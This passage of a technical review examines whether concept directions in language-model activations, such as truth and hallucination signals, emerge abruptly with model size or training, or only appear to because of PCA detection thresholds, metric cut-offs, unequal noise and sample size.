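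The theory has the opposite difficulty in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark report that true and false statements separate clearly in the top two components for their curated datasets, which include the negated translations. For the top component to put 90% of those 354 statements on the correct side in the 70B model, ℓ would have to be about 8.7, at which an ideal classifier would be right 99.8% of the time. Either the truth signal is that strong, or the noise occupies far fewer than 8,192 directions.

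### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about what language models can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric.

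Schaeffer and colleagues start from a model whose chance p of getting each token right improves smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be correct to score, accuracy is about p^L. Suppose p is 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% at four model sizes. For a five-token answer, accuracy is then 3%, 17%, 59% and 90%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with size, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first.

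Schaeffer and colleagues named a second cause, which is the closest counterpart to a measurement threshold. A test set can be too small to detect low accuracy. A model that is right 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance.

Switching from PCA to a labelled probe is like switching from exact match to token edits, because both replace a jump with a smooth curve without new data from the model. Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps with an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. The score is about 3 for the labelled accuracies of the four hypothetical models, the same as for four evenly spaced points on a straight line. It is infinite for the PCA overlaps because their typical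 step is zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest metric artefact, in which a score that rises smoothly with scale jumps from 0 to 1 because it is reported only as above or below a cut-off. The comparison with the BBP threshold in PCA is limited, because the researcher chooses the metric, but the dimensions and the sample size determine the threshold, √γ.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci dispute much of the metric argument. They point out that counting token edits is a poor way to measure arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one small error. They also object that plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look smooth. Some tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic symbols, jump even under metrics that give partial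 credit. However, the survey also describes a statistical analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models, which found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks.

A small model may also lack a signal because it cannot perform the necessary computation. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a certain retrieval problem at a given difficulty. If a concept depended on such a computation, a model with too few layers would have no signal to detect, whatever the metric or the sample.

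### When the jump is a matter of luck

Most comparisons across model sizes use one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually over most of the range of sizes, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

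The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so it was not an artefact of the metric. They also found a real minimum capacity. The successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so they approximated it with Qwen2.5. They gave the last attention layer and the output matrix new random weights, then continued training the whole model, 80 times for each size and data mixture. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, runs of the 0.5B model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B model consistently scored around or above 25%.

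If concept directions behave the same way, a jump between two released models may reflect one unlucky training run and one lucky one. Suppose the chance that a model forms a direction is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. With one model per size, there is a 64% chance that the direction is absent up to some size and present from then on. The researcher would see a clean threshold even though the probability rose steadily. The small model really does lack the direction, though retraining it with other seeds might produce one. Zhao and colleagues measured the models' answers rather than directions in their activations, so their results don't establish whether directions form in some runs and not others.

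### Where a cut-off puts the point of emergence

A concept seems to emerge suddenly, even when accuracy rises smoothly, if the researcher counts it as present only once accuracy passes some level. The table applies five such levels to labelled probes on the four hypothetical models.

| Accuracy required | Smallest hidden size that passes with 1,000 statements | With 10,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
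| 70% | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 75% | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 80% | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| 85% | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| 95% | none | 8,192 |

The signal appears to emerge suddenly only because of the cut-off. Raising the requirement from 70% to 80% moves the point of emergence from the second model to the fourth, and collecting ten times as many statements moves it back to the second.

The same thing happens across the layers of real models. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained probes on six models to identify the misconception behind a wrong maths answer, and separate probes to tell whether an answer was correct. They defined the emergence layer as the first layer where a probe's score completes a set fraction of its rise from chance to its peak. At 60%, 70% and 80%, misconceptions emerged before correctness in all six models. At 90%, the order reversed in Qwen2.5-3B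 and Gemma-2-9B, because their misconception scores kept rising until the last layers. A higher cut-off delays a slowly rising curve more than one that levels off early, so it can change which concept emerges first as well as the layer where each emerges.

### A missing test

A literature search found no study that tests the spectral explanation across model sizes, though one may exist. Such a study would have to estimate ℓ for the same concept in several models and check whether PCA begins to find the direction where ℓ passes the threshold. Vicidomini's work, which is close in scope, obtains directions from unlabelled pairs in fourteen models from six families. It compares their held-out scores with scores from shuffled data, allowing for the choice of the best layer, but does not compare them with a detectability threshold. It also shows how easily a few models can suggest a misleading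 trend. Attention and feed-forward layers affect the truth direction in opposite ways after the layer where it is strongest. This pattern had appeared to depend on scale in four models, but it did not follow parameter count in ten.

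## Do real activations behave as the theory assumes?

Real activations vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, whereas the theory assumes equal noise in every direction. A concept can therefore be missing from a PCA plot because other features vary more, and collecting more statements will not make it appear. Real datasets also contain extreme activations and near-duplicate prompts, which make a sample less informative than its size suggests.

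### How unequal is the variance?

The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

When k directions share all the variance equally, D equals k, so D can serve as an effective dimension. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured D at the final layer of six models on Wikipedia text.

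| Model | Hidden size | Participation ratio | Directions that hold 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

In every model, the effective dimension is smaller than the hidden size, but the gap varies widely. Qwen2.5-7B is four times as wide as Qwen2.5-0.5B but has a slightly lower participation ratio. If that is typical, the PCA threshold rises much more slowly with model width than √d, and a growing signal crosses it more easily than the equal-noise calculations suggest. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

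The last two columns differ because the variances have a long tail. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variances inside feed-forward layers as a power law, in which the kth largest is proportional to k^(−α), and reports α of about 1.1 to 1.3 for LLaMA models. A power law with α = 1.2 over 3,584 dimensions would have a participation ratio of about 15 and 90% of its variance in about 510 directions. Those values are fairly close to Qwen2.5-7B's. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with hidden sizes around 5,000.

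These measurements cover many kinds of text or all the tokens in a prompt. Activations recorded only at the final full stop of statements that share a template could have a different spectrum.

### A threshold for unequal noise

*Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) extended the spiked model to noise whose variance differs between directions. Let τ be the total variance along the concept direction, including noise, and let λᵢ be the noise variances along the other directions. If the noise along the concept direction is uncorrelated with the rest, the concept produces an eigenvalue of its own when

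(1/n) Σ λᵢ² / (τ − λᵢ)² < 1

When every λᵢ equals 1, this becomes the BBP threshold, ℓ > √γ. When the noise is equal in k directions and zero elsewhere, it becomes ℓ > √(k/n). A small k could explain why 354 negated translations separated so clearly in the 70B LLaMA-2 model. The threshold is 4.81 if the noise is equal in all 8,192 dimensions, but it would be 0.24 if the noise were equal in 20 dimensions and zero in the rest.

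However, a single effective dimension cannot replace the whole spectrum. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, with a noise variance of 10 in 100 directions and 0.1 in the other 3,996. The participation ratio is 195. A concept adds a variance of 0.4 along one of the low-noise directions, where its signal strength is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Someone who knew the direction could classify 98% of statements correctly.

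With 1,000 statements, the condition holds if τ is between 0.31 and 6.8, or above 13.2. The concept has τ = 0.5, so it produces its own eigenvalue, and the corresponding component has an overlap of 0.34 with the true direction. But that eigenvalue lies in the gap between the quiet-noise and loud-noise eigenvalues, which makes it the 101st largest. *Spiked sample covariance matrices with possibly multiple bulk components* (2017) derives the behaviour of such outliers. A plot of the top two components would not show the concept, however many statements were used. To reach the top, the concept would need a total variance above 13.2 with 1,000 statements, or above 10 with unlimited data.

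Unequal noise can also make the transition more abrupt. In the basic model, the overlap grows gradually from zero once the signal passes the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) analyses two classes of random matrices in which the overlap can jump from zero to a positive value. It does not test whether language-model activations belong to either class.

### Where do concepts lie in the spectrum?

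Some concepts vary enough to reach the top principal components, as truth does in the 70B LLaMA-2 model, but others do not. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, linear probes could tell which of two sets of training data a model had learned more recently. Yet the two classes overlapped completely when plotted on the first two principal components, each of which explained less than 7% of the variance.

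A concept can be missing from the top two components without lying deep in the tail. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to distinguish factual from hallucinated answers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.795 with the top five components, 0.925 with the top 100 and 0.940 with all dimensions. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) similarly found that keeping only the first 64 components barely affected difference-in-means probes.

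*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), the broadest study of where concepts lie, located 27 word-level concepts, such as verb tense, in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It ranked directions by how much the rows of the unembedding matrix vary along them, rather than by how much activations vary. On average, the highest-variance directions that together hold 93% of this variance contain only half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for random directions.

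Random directions also lie mostly in the quiet part, because most directions are quiet. Using a related measure, Acharya and colleagues found that concepts lie further into the tail than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. They got similar results with other ways of finding concepts, but some of that support is weak. For probes on Qwen2.5-3B, the score was −0.185, hardly different from −0.175 for random directions in the same model.

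If concepts moved from low-variance to high-variance directions as models grew, PCA would start finding them in larger models. Acharya and colleagues see no clear trend of this kind in the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. However, they analyzed the spectrum of the output matrix, so their result cannot rule out such a shift in activation variance.

High variance is also a poor guide to what a model uses. Quemy pushed GPT-2's final activations along the eight directions with the most variance. This changed the model's predictions only about a fifth as much as equally large pushes in random directions did.

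### When features change places

Competition between features can look like emergence even with unlimited data. Suppose a surface feature, such as whether a statement contains the word "eighty", has a variance of 5 in every model, while the variance of truth grows slowly with model size. The top component is the direction with the most variance, so it switches from the surface feature to truth when the variance of truth exceeds 5. If the two features have a small covariance, the top component turns quickly instead of jumping.

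| Variance of truth | Overlap of top component with truth, no covariance | With a covariance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5.1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 0.96 |

A plot of two components would show both of these features. But with several strong surface features, the same switch happens when truth exceeds the second largest of them.

This could explain why the LLaMA-2 plots change with model size, even if no new direction appears. Surface features would vary most in the 7B model, the relative size of the two numbers in the 13B model, and truth in the 70B model. The 13B results fit this account, because probes transferred well even though the plot showed no common truth direction. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model, so its truth signal may have been weak as well as varying less than the surface features.

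Two such features do swap rank across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares a general truth direction with one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explain about 33% each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. γ is the same at every layer, so it cannot explain the swap.

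A feature outranked by stronger ones may still be visible in a lower component, whereas one hidden by sampling noise would not be. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) describes an extreme case in data from the training of small language models, where every eigenvalue is at least ten times the BBP threshold. The threshold is then irrelevant, and the largest gap in the spectrum separates strong signals from weaker ones.

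### Why whitening often fails

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which should stop high-variance directions from dominating. It works well if the researcher knows the noise in each direction. The table shows theoretical accuracies with 1,000 statements for the concept in the example that has 100 high-variance directions.

| Method | Accuracy on new statements |
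|---|---|
| Classifier that knows the direction | 98% |
| Difference in means after whitening with the known noise | 92% |
| Difference in means without whitening | 55% |
| Top principal component | 50% |

Directions with large noise make the difference in means less accurate, because the class averages differ most by chance in those directions. Without whitening, the method would need about 100,000 statements to reach 86%.

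In practice, researchers have to estimate the noise, often from the same activations. If n is no larger than d, the sample has zero variance in some directions, so rescaling would divide by zero. Whitening only the directions in which the sample varies avoids this, but it puts every training point at the same distance from every other, whatever its label. It also makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal, so PCA can no longer distinguish between those directions.

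Estimates are also unreliable when n is slightly larger than d. Least-squares regression implicitly whitens the data, weighting each principal component by its covariance with the labels divided by its variance. A small chance covariance can therefore give a low-variance direction a large weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses this framework to explain why unregularised probes favour directions that predict a feature but do not have the expected effect when researchers intervene on them.

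Lee and colleagues found that whitening lowered the average AUROC of regularised logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790. Their TruthfulQA training sets had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the models' 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. A gentler correction, which pulls the estimated noise toward equal variance before dividing by it, gave 0.920, compared with 0.834 for the difference in means. Unequal noise therefore contains useful information, but a probe needs regularisation to use it safely. A larger set of unlabelled activations would also improve the noise estimate if its noise resembles that of the labelled statements.

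### Is the signal a shift in means?

The two-cloud model assumes that a concept moves the average activation and leaves the spread unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that this describes hallucination well, at least for answers supplied by a dataset rather than generated by the model. The class means were 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along the line joining them, although this shift accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. The two classes also had similar spectra, and a small neural network did no better than a linear probe.

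Lee and colleagues rely more on their finding that detection fell to chance (AUROC 0.499) when they removed the mean-shift direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the two classes have the same average in the training data, logistic regression fits best with all its weights at zero. The same would happen for any concept, even one with a strong nonlinear signal.

The direction of the shift depends heavily on the dataset. Directions computed from halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine similarity of about 0.85. Across the three pairs formed by TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, the average was only 0.12. Random directions would average about 0.01, so the datasets' directions overlap slightly, but pooling the datasets would add few useful samples of a common direction. In a small test on answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction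 computed from the supplied answers scored 0.477, no better than chance.

With labels, the signal grows gradually with model size. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.912, 0.922, 0.949, 0.967 and 0.969 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The number of examples stayed the same while the models became wider, so more data per dimension cannot explain the rise.

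### Extreme activations and repeated prompts

PCA is very sensitive to extreme values. In the equal-noise model with 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation has a length of about 64 and the bulk of the eigenvalues ends at 9.14. If one activation is ten times as long as the others, it alone produces an eigenvalue of about 410, and the top component points in its direction. The standard theorems exclude noise with very heavy tails for this reason. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* avoids the problem by scaling every activation to the same length, which also discards any information in the lengths.

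Language models have a few coordinates with enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Quemy explains that such a coordinate is nearly constant, so its average accounts for most of its size. Centring the data removes the average, but a small relative variation in a huge value can still dominate the remaining variance. Quemy suspects that these coordinates are the top variance directions in GPT-2.

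Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective number of samples. Suppose 1,000 statements consist of 100 groups of ten paraphrases, with the same label within each group and a noise correlation of 0.5 between paraphrases. Each class average is then as noisy as with 182 independent statements, because the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5. For a concept with ℓ = 1.64 and 4,096 dimensions of equal noise, the overlap of the difference in means with the true direction drops from 0.29 to 0.07. If paraphrases of one statement appear in both the training and test sets, held-out accuracy will also be too high.

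A related problem is that more combinations of the same few words cannot provide the information that new words would. The 1,980 "larger than" statements about LLaMA-2 use only 45 numbers, so each number appears in 88 of them. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model of sequences with a finite vocabulary, a detection threshold remains even with infinitely many sequences.

### Spectra change during pretraining

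The spectrum also changes during a model's training, so a concept's position in it can change even if its own variance does not. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. At each checkpoint they recorded final-token activations for 15,000 text sequences and calculated an effective rank, defined as

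exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of variance along the ith component. Like the participation ratio, it equals k when k directions share the variance equally, but it gives more weight to the tail.

The effective rank first collapsed as the learning rate ramped up, then grew two- to threefold and later fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. Across PCA plots from different checkpoints, a concept could appear because competing features lost variance, or disappear because they gained it. Li and colleagues measured the overall spectrum rather than individual concepts, so their results do not show how often this happens.

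Comparing models of different sizes raises a similar problem. *Spectral Lens* (2026) measures the tail of the spectrum at higher ranks in larger models, on the grounds that larger models learn a greater number of distinct feature directions before the tail begins. A concept at the 50th component could therefore be in the tail of a small model but among the well-learned features of a large one.

### Random-matrix tests on activations

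Several methods compare activation spectra with the Marchenko–Pastur law, even though it assumes that noise has equal variance in every direction. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use this difference to detect hallucinations while a model generates text. They argue that the law applies because layer normalisation standardises activations. But it standardises the coordinates within each activation, which does not equalise the variance between directions across a dataset. The method also uses short windows of consecutive tokens, whose activations are unlikely to be independent.

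*EigenTrack* also misstates the BBP threshold. It measures a spike by the variance it adds but uses 1 + √γ, the threshold for total variance. It then equates this condition with total variance exceeding the edge of the bulk. For 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions, that edge is 9.14, whereas the correct threshold for total variance is 3.02. These errors undermine the explanation that a hallucinating model's activations drift toward pure noise. They do not invalidate the measured results, such as an AUROC of 0.89 on a 7B LLaMA model, because a classifier learns from labelled examples how to use the spectral features.

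*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) repeats the incorrect threshold and compresses models by discarding directions below the edge of the bulk. This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a small language model, with no loss of accuracy on average. But the edge's position depends on an estimate of the noise variance, which Ettori sets from an adjustable quantile of the observed eigenvalues. The edge is therefore a setting that controls the amount of compression, not a statistical test of whether a direction contains signal.

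Even with equal noise, the usual edge can be wrong. Fleig and Nemenman (2021), in *Statistical properties of large data sets with linear latent features*, show that in standardised data, signals take up part of the total variance and leave less for the noise. If signals account for half of the variance, the noise bulk ends at about half the usual edge. Discarding everything below the usual edge would then remove real signals.

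A better approach is to estimate the noise spectrum from the data. *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix* (2020) fits a model of unequal noise to the bulk, simulates data without spikes, and counts only the eigenvalues that exceed those in the simulations. This corrects the threshold but cannot identify the cause of an outlier. The two directions that hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small would almost certainly pass such a test, yet Quemy found that removing the variation along them barely changed the model's predictions.

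## Can a threshold in training make the model itself change abruptly?

Simple mathematical models can change abruptly when training crosses a threshold. A language model learns from a finite amount of text, so a pattern in that text can be too weak for the model to learn, just as a concept can be too weak for a researcher to find in a small sample. Once there is enough data, the model begins to form a direction for the pattern. The cause is statistical, but the model itself changes. In language models trained on ordinary text, most of the evidence shows directions forming gradually, and how often the relevant facts appear in the text seems to matter a great deal.

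Collecting more activations can cross a measurement threshold, but only more training, different data or a different model can cross a learning threshold. Both thresholds can limit the same experiment.

### Pretraining and probing as two samples

Njaradi and colleagues analysed a PCA model of pretraining with separate samples for pretraining and probing. In the pretraining stage, PCA finds the top m components of n_u unlabelled examples in d dimensions. In the probing stage, linear regression learns a task from n_l new labelled examples, using only their positions along those m components. Each stage has its own aspect ratio, γ_u = d/n_u for pretraining and γ_l = d/n_l for probing.

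Only the pretraining stage has a BBP threshold, at ℓ = √γ_u. The regression doesn't have one because it uses labels, but its error peaks when the number of labelled examples equals m. Linear discriminant analysis has the same kind of instability when n is close to d.

How much harm the threshold does depends on how many components the model keeps. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a concept with ℓ = 1.64 in 4,096 dimensions, which an ideal classifier identifies with 90% accuracy. The table applies the formulas of Njaradi and colleagues to the two-cloud model and assumes the researcher has unlimited labels, so any shortfall from 90% is due to pretraining.

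| Pretraining examples | Threshold √γ_u | Accuracy using the top component | Share of the concept direction kept by all components | Accuracy using all components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.86 | 50% | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 50% | 0.46 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 66% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 4,000 | 1.01 | 79% | 0.99 | 90% |

With 1,000 pretraining examples, the concept is below the threshold, and a model that keeps only the top component loses it so completely that no number of labels can recover it. But the 1,000 components together contain almost half of the concept direction's squared length, which is enough for a probe to reach 81%. In this theory, a learning threshold erases a concept only when the model compresses its data heavily.

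The best number of components to keep can also change abruptly. When labelled examples are scarce, the probing error often has two low points, one with very few components and one with nearly all of them. As pretraining data increase, the first becomes lower than the second, and the best number switches from nearly all to very few. The lowest achievable error does not jump, because the two low points have the same error at the switch.

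In this theory, d is the dimension of the data and a model's width corresponds to m, so widening the model does not raise the learning threshold. Using ten times as many pretraining examples lowers that threshold by a factor of 3.2. The researcher's measurement threshold for PCA, however, rises with hidden size. If larger models are trained on more data, the learning threshold can fall as models grow while the measurement threshold rises.

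### Testing the two-stage theory on Pythia

Njaradi and colleagues tested their predictions on Pythia models, using the number of training steps as a stand-in for n_u. They projected each checkpoint's activations onto the top m components and trained a linear probe to classify sentence sentiment. With 2,000 labelled examples, later checkpoints did best with fewer components, as the theory predicts for a model with plenty of pretraining data and few labels. With more labelled examples, accuracy rose steadily with m. With only about 100, the best m was large again, which they attribute to weak alignment between sentiment and the leading components.

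The pattern was similar across nine language tasks and in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, with no systematic effect of size. Corrupting some labels reduced the best number of components, which also agrees with the theory.

These tests all concern how many components to keep, and none shows a concept direction forming at a critical amount of pretraining. The BBP formula also assumes that noise has equal variance in every direction, whereas the variances of Pythia's activations approximately follow a power law.

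A closer test used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Linear autoencoders switched between large and small representations where the theory predicts. Nonlinear ones deviated from the theory's predictions when pretraining data were scarce, which is also when autoencoders tend to memorise their training examples. Language models are nonlinear too, so the theory is least trustworthy for them when pretraining data are scarce, where a learning threshold would matter most.

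### A limit that more sequences cannot remove

*How Does Attention Help?* analyses a case with two barriers, one set by the vocabulary and one by the number of sequences. The vocabulary is a fixed table of V word vectors in d dimensions. Half have mean μ and half have mean −μ, and each vector has its own random noise. The words in a sequence tend to come from the same half. Fixed attention weights average each sequence's word vectors into a single vector, and PCA on N such averages estimates the direction of μ.

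More sequences do not average away the noise in the table, because every sequence reuses the same V word vectors. Let δ = d/V, and let ρ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise after averaging. According to the paper, PCA finds nothing, even with infinitely many sequences, unless

ρ > δ + √δ

Above this barrier, the overlap with infinitely many sequences is 1 − δ/(ρ − δ)², which is the vocabulary factor. With a finite number of sequences, there is a second barrier, and the overlap is the vocabulary factor multiplied by a factor for finite sampling. For example, if δ = 0.25 and ρ = 1.25, the vocabulary factor is 0.75. If the finite-sampling factor is 0.6, the overlap is 0.45, and adding more sequences cannot raise it above 0.75.

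If the table belongs to a finished model and a researcher chooses the sequences, the vocabulary factor is a property of the model and the sampling factor is a limit of measurement. Attention affects both factors. If only three of ten positions carry a shared signal, the best attention weights make ρ almost twice as large as equal weights do. A model that learned which positions to attend to could therefore cross both barriers without changing its word vectors, although the paper keeps the attention weights fixed.

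The paper describes the overlap as jumping to a positive value at the vocabulary barrier, but its formula gives zero there and rises continuously. The barrier's position is also doubtful, because the derivation leaves out chance covariances between the signal and the noise in the table. With one word per sequence and unlimited sequences, the problem reduces to ordinary PCA on V points in two clouds, for which the threshold is √δ. At δ = 0.25 that threshold is 0.5, while the paper's formula gives 0.75, even though the paper reports close agreement with simulations. Both calculations imply that a finite vocabulary imposes a barrier.

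### Facts first, truth later

The clearest example of an abrupt change during training comes from a small transformer trained by Ravfogel and colleagues. It memorised facts within 1,000 batches but separated true from false only after about 7,500. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and the model's hidden size was 256.

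Tracking truth can reduce the model's loss because the truth of the first pair predicts the truth of the second. If the first attribute is wrong, the second will be random, so the model should not confidently predict the memorised answer. With many possible attributes, the largest possible reduction in loss is the binary entropy of the share of true sequences, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The model also cannot distinguish false pairs from true ones until it has memorised the facts. Both points help explain why the direction forms late. It appeared later when a higher share of sequences were true. It still formed at 99.9%, but not at 100%, when tracking truth has no benefit.

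The jump is unlikely to be an artefact of the probe, because the model's predictions also changed at about the time the probe began to work. After a false pair, the model became less confident in the memorised answer. This learning threshold is one of training time rather than of the number of facts to learn from, because the model had already memorised all of them.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the direction arises. Along the leading component of the embeddings, each subject's vector is roughly the opposite of its correct attribute's vector. Attention averages the two, so true pairs largely cancel and land near the origin, while false pairs are more likely to land further away. A linear classifier cannot separate points at the centre from points that surround them. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which makes the two groups linearly separable. Before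 the rescaling, the linear probe did no better than always guessing the more common label, although the vectors' lengths already differed between true and false pairs.

Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on pairs of real factual sentences, also memorised first and separated true from false later. Pythia-6.9B, trained on ordinary text, showed a more gradual pattern:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for the truth of the context |
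|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here knowledge and the truth signal grow together. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect this is because a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training. If truth became readable suddenly for each group of facts but at different times, the overall average would still rise smoothly. The scores are too noisy to reveal small jumps. Near the end of training, for example, the AUROC dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 and then recovered to 0.831. In Pythia, the separation built up over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling creates it.

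Tracking truth can help a model predict ordinary text. In 2,913 news articles with labelled events, only 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article were both false, but this was about twice the rate expected by chance. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to restore some of the lost probability. These results fit the explanation, but they do not show that the direction formed for this reason.

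### When concepts become steerable

Steering means changing a model's output by modifying its activations, for instance by adding a concept direction. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that concepts become steerable during intermediate stages of training. Even closely related concepts, such as anger and sadness, became steerable at different stages. Concepts also became more separable in the activations as training went on, and this increase correlated strongly with the onset of steerability.

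An event that affects the whole model, such as a change in the learning rate, would probably affect anger and sadness at the same time. Different timing suggests a cause specific to each concept, possibly how often relevant examples appear in the training text.

### How often must a fact appear?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested the role of frequency directly. They studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that turns the model's representation of any subject, such as France, into its representation of the answer, Paris. Such a map consists of a matrix and a constant vector, so it can express more than a concept direction, which is a single vector.

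They estimated each map by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples. They tested the map by using it to edit the representation of a subject, to try to make the model give a different subject's answer. A successful edit would make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar rather than the trumpet. They then counted how often each subject and its answer had occurred together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

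The success rate of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of these counts. For each model, Merullo and colleagues reported the average count above which edits succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training were very likely to have a good linear map already, so training time seems to matter mainly because it brings more exposure. These thresholds come from applying a 90% cut-off to a rising trend, so they are not evidence of a sharp transition. Some relations formed good maps with fewer co-occurrences than the threshold.

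A frequency threshold that depends on model size could produce apparent emergence with scale. A relation whose pairs co-occur 3,000 times on average is above the threshold for OLMo-7B but below the one for OLMo-1B. Someone comparing the two models could conclude that the linear representation emerges between 1 and 7 billion parameters, when the larger model just needs fewer examples. The evidence for this effect of size is only suggestive because it comes from three models. GPT-J has the lowest threshold although it is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B, so other differences between the models must matter too.

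The BBP threshold is a poor explanation for these results, because Merullo and colleagues used the same eight examples for a relation at every checkpoint and computed derivatives inside the model instead of searching for a high-variance direction in noisy activations. They acknowledge a more general version of the problem, which is that linear representations of common concepts might simply be easier to find with current methods.

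A model can also answer factual questions correctly without representing the facts in this way. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked for that relation. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, 65% of edits worked at some checkpoints while only 42% of answers were correct, but this gap closed with further training.

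The evidence is correlational, because nobody in this study retrained the model after changing how often a fact appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as open questions whether co-occurrence causes linear representations and whether other factors also matter.

### Limited room for features

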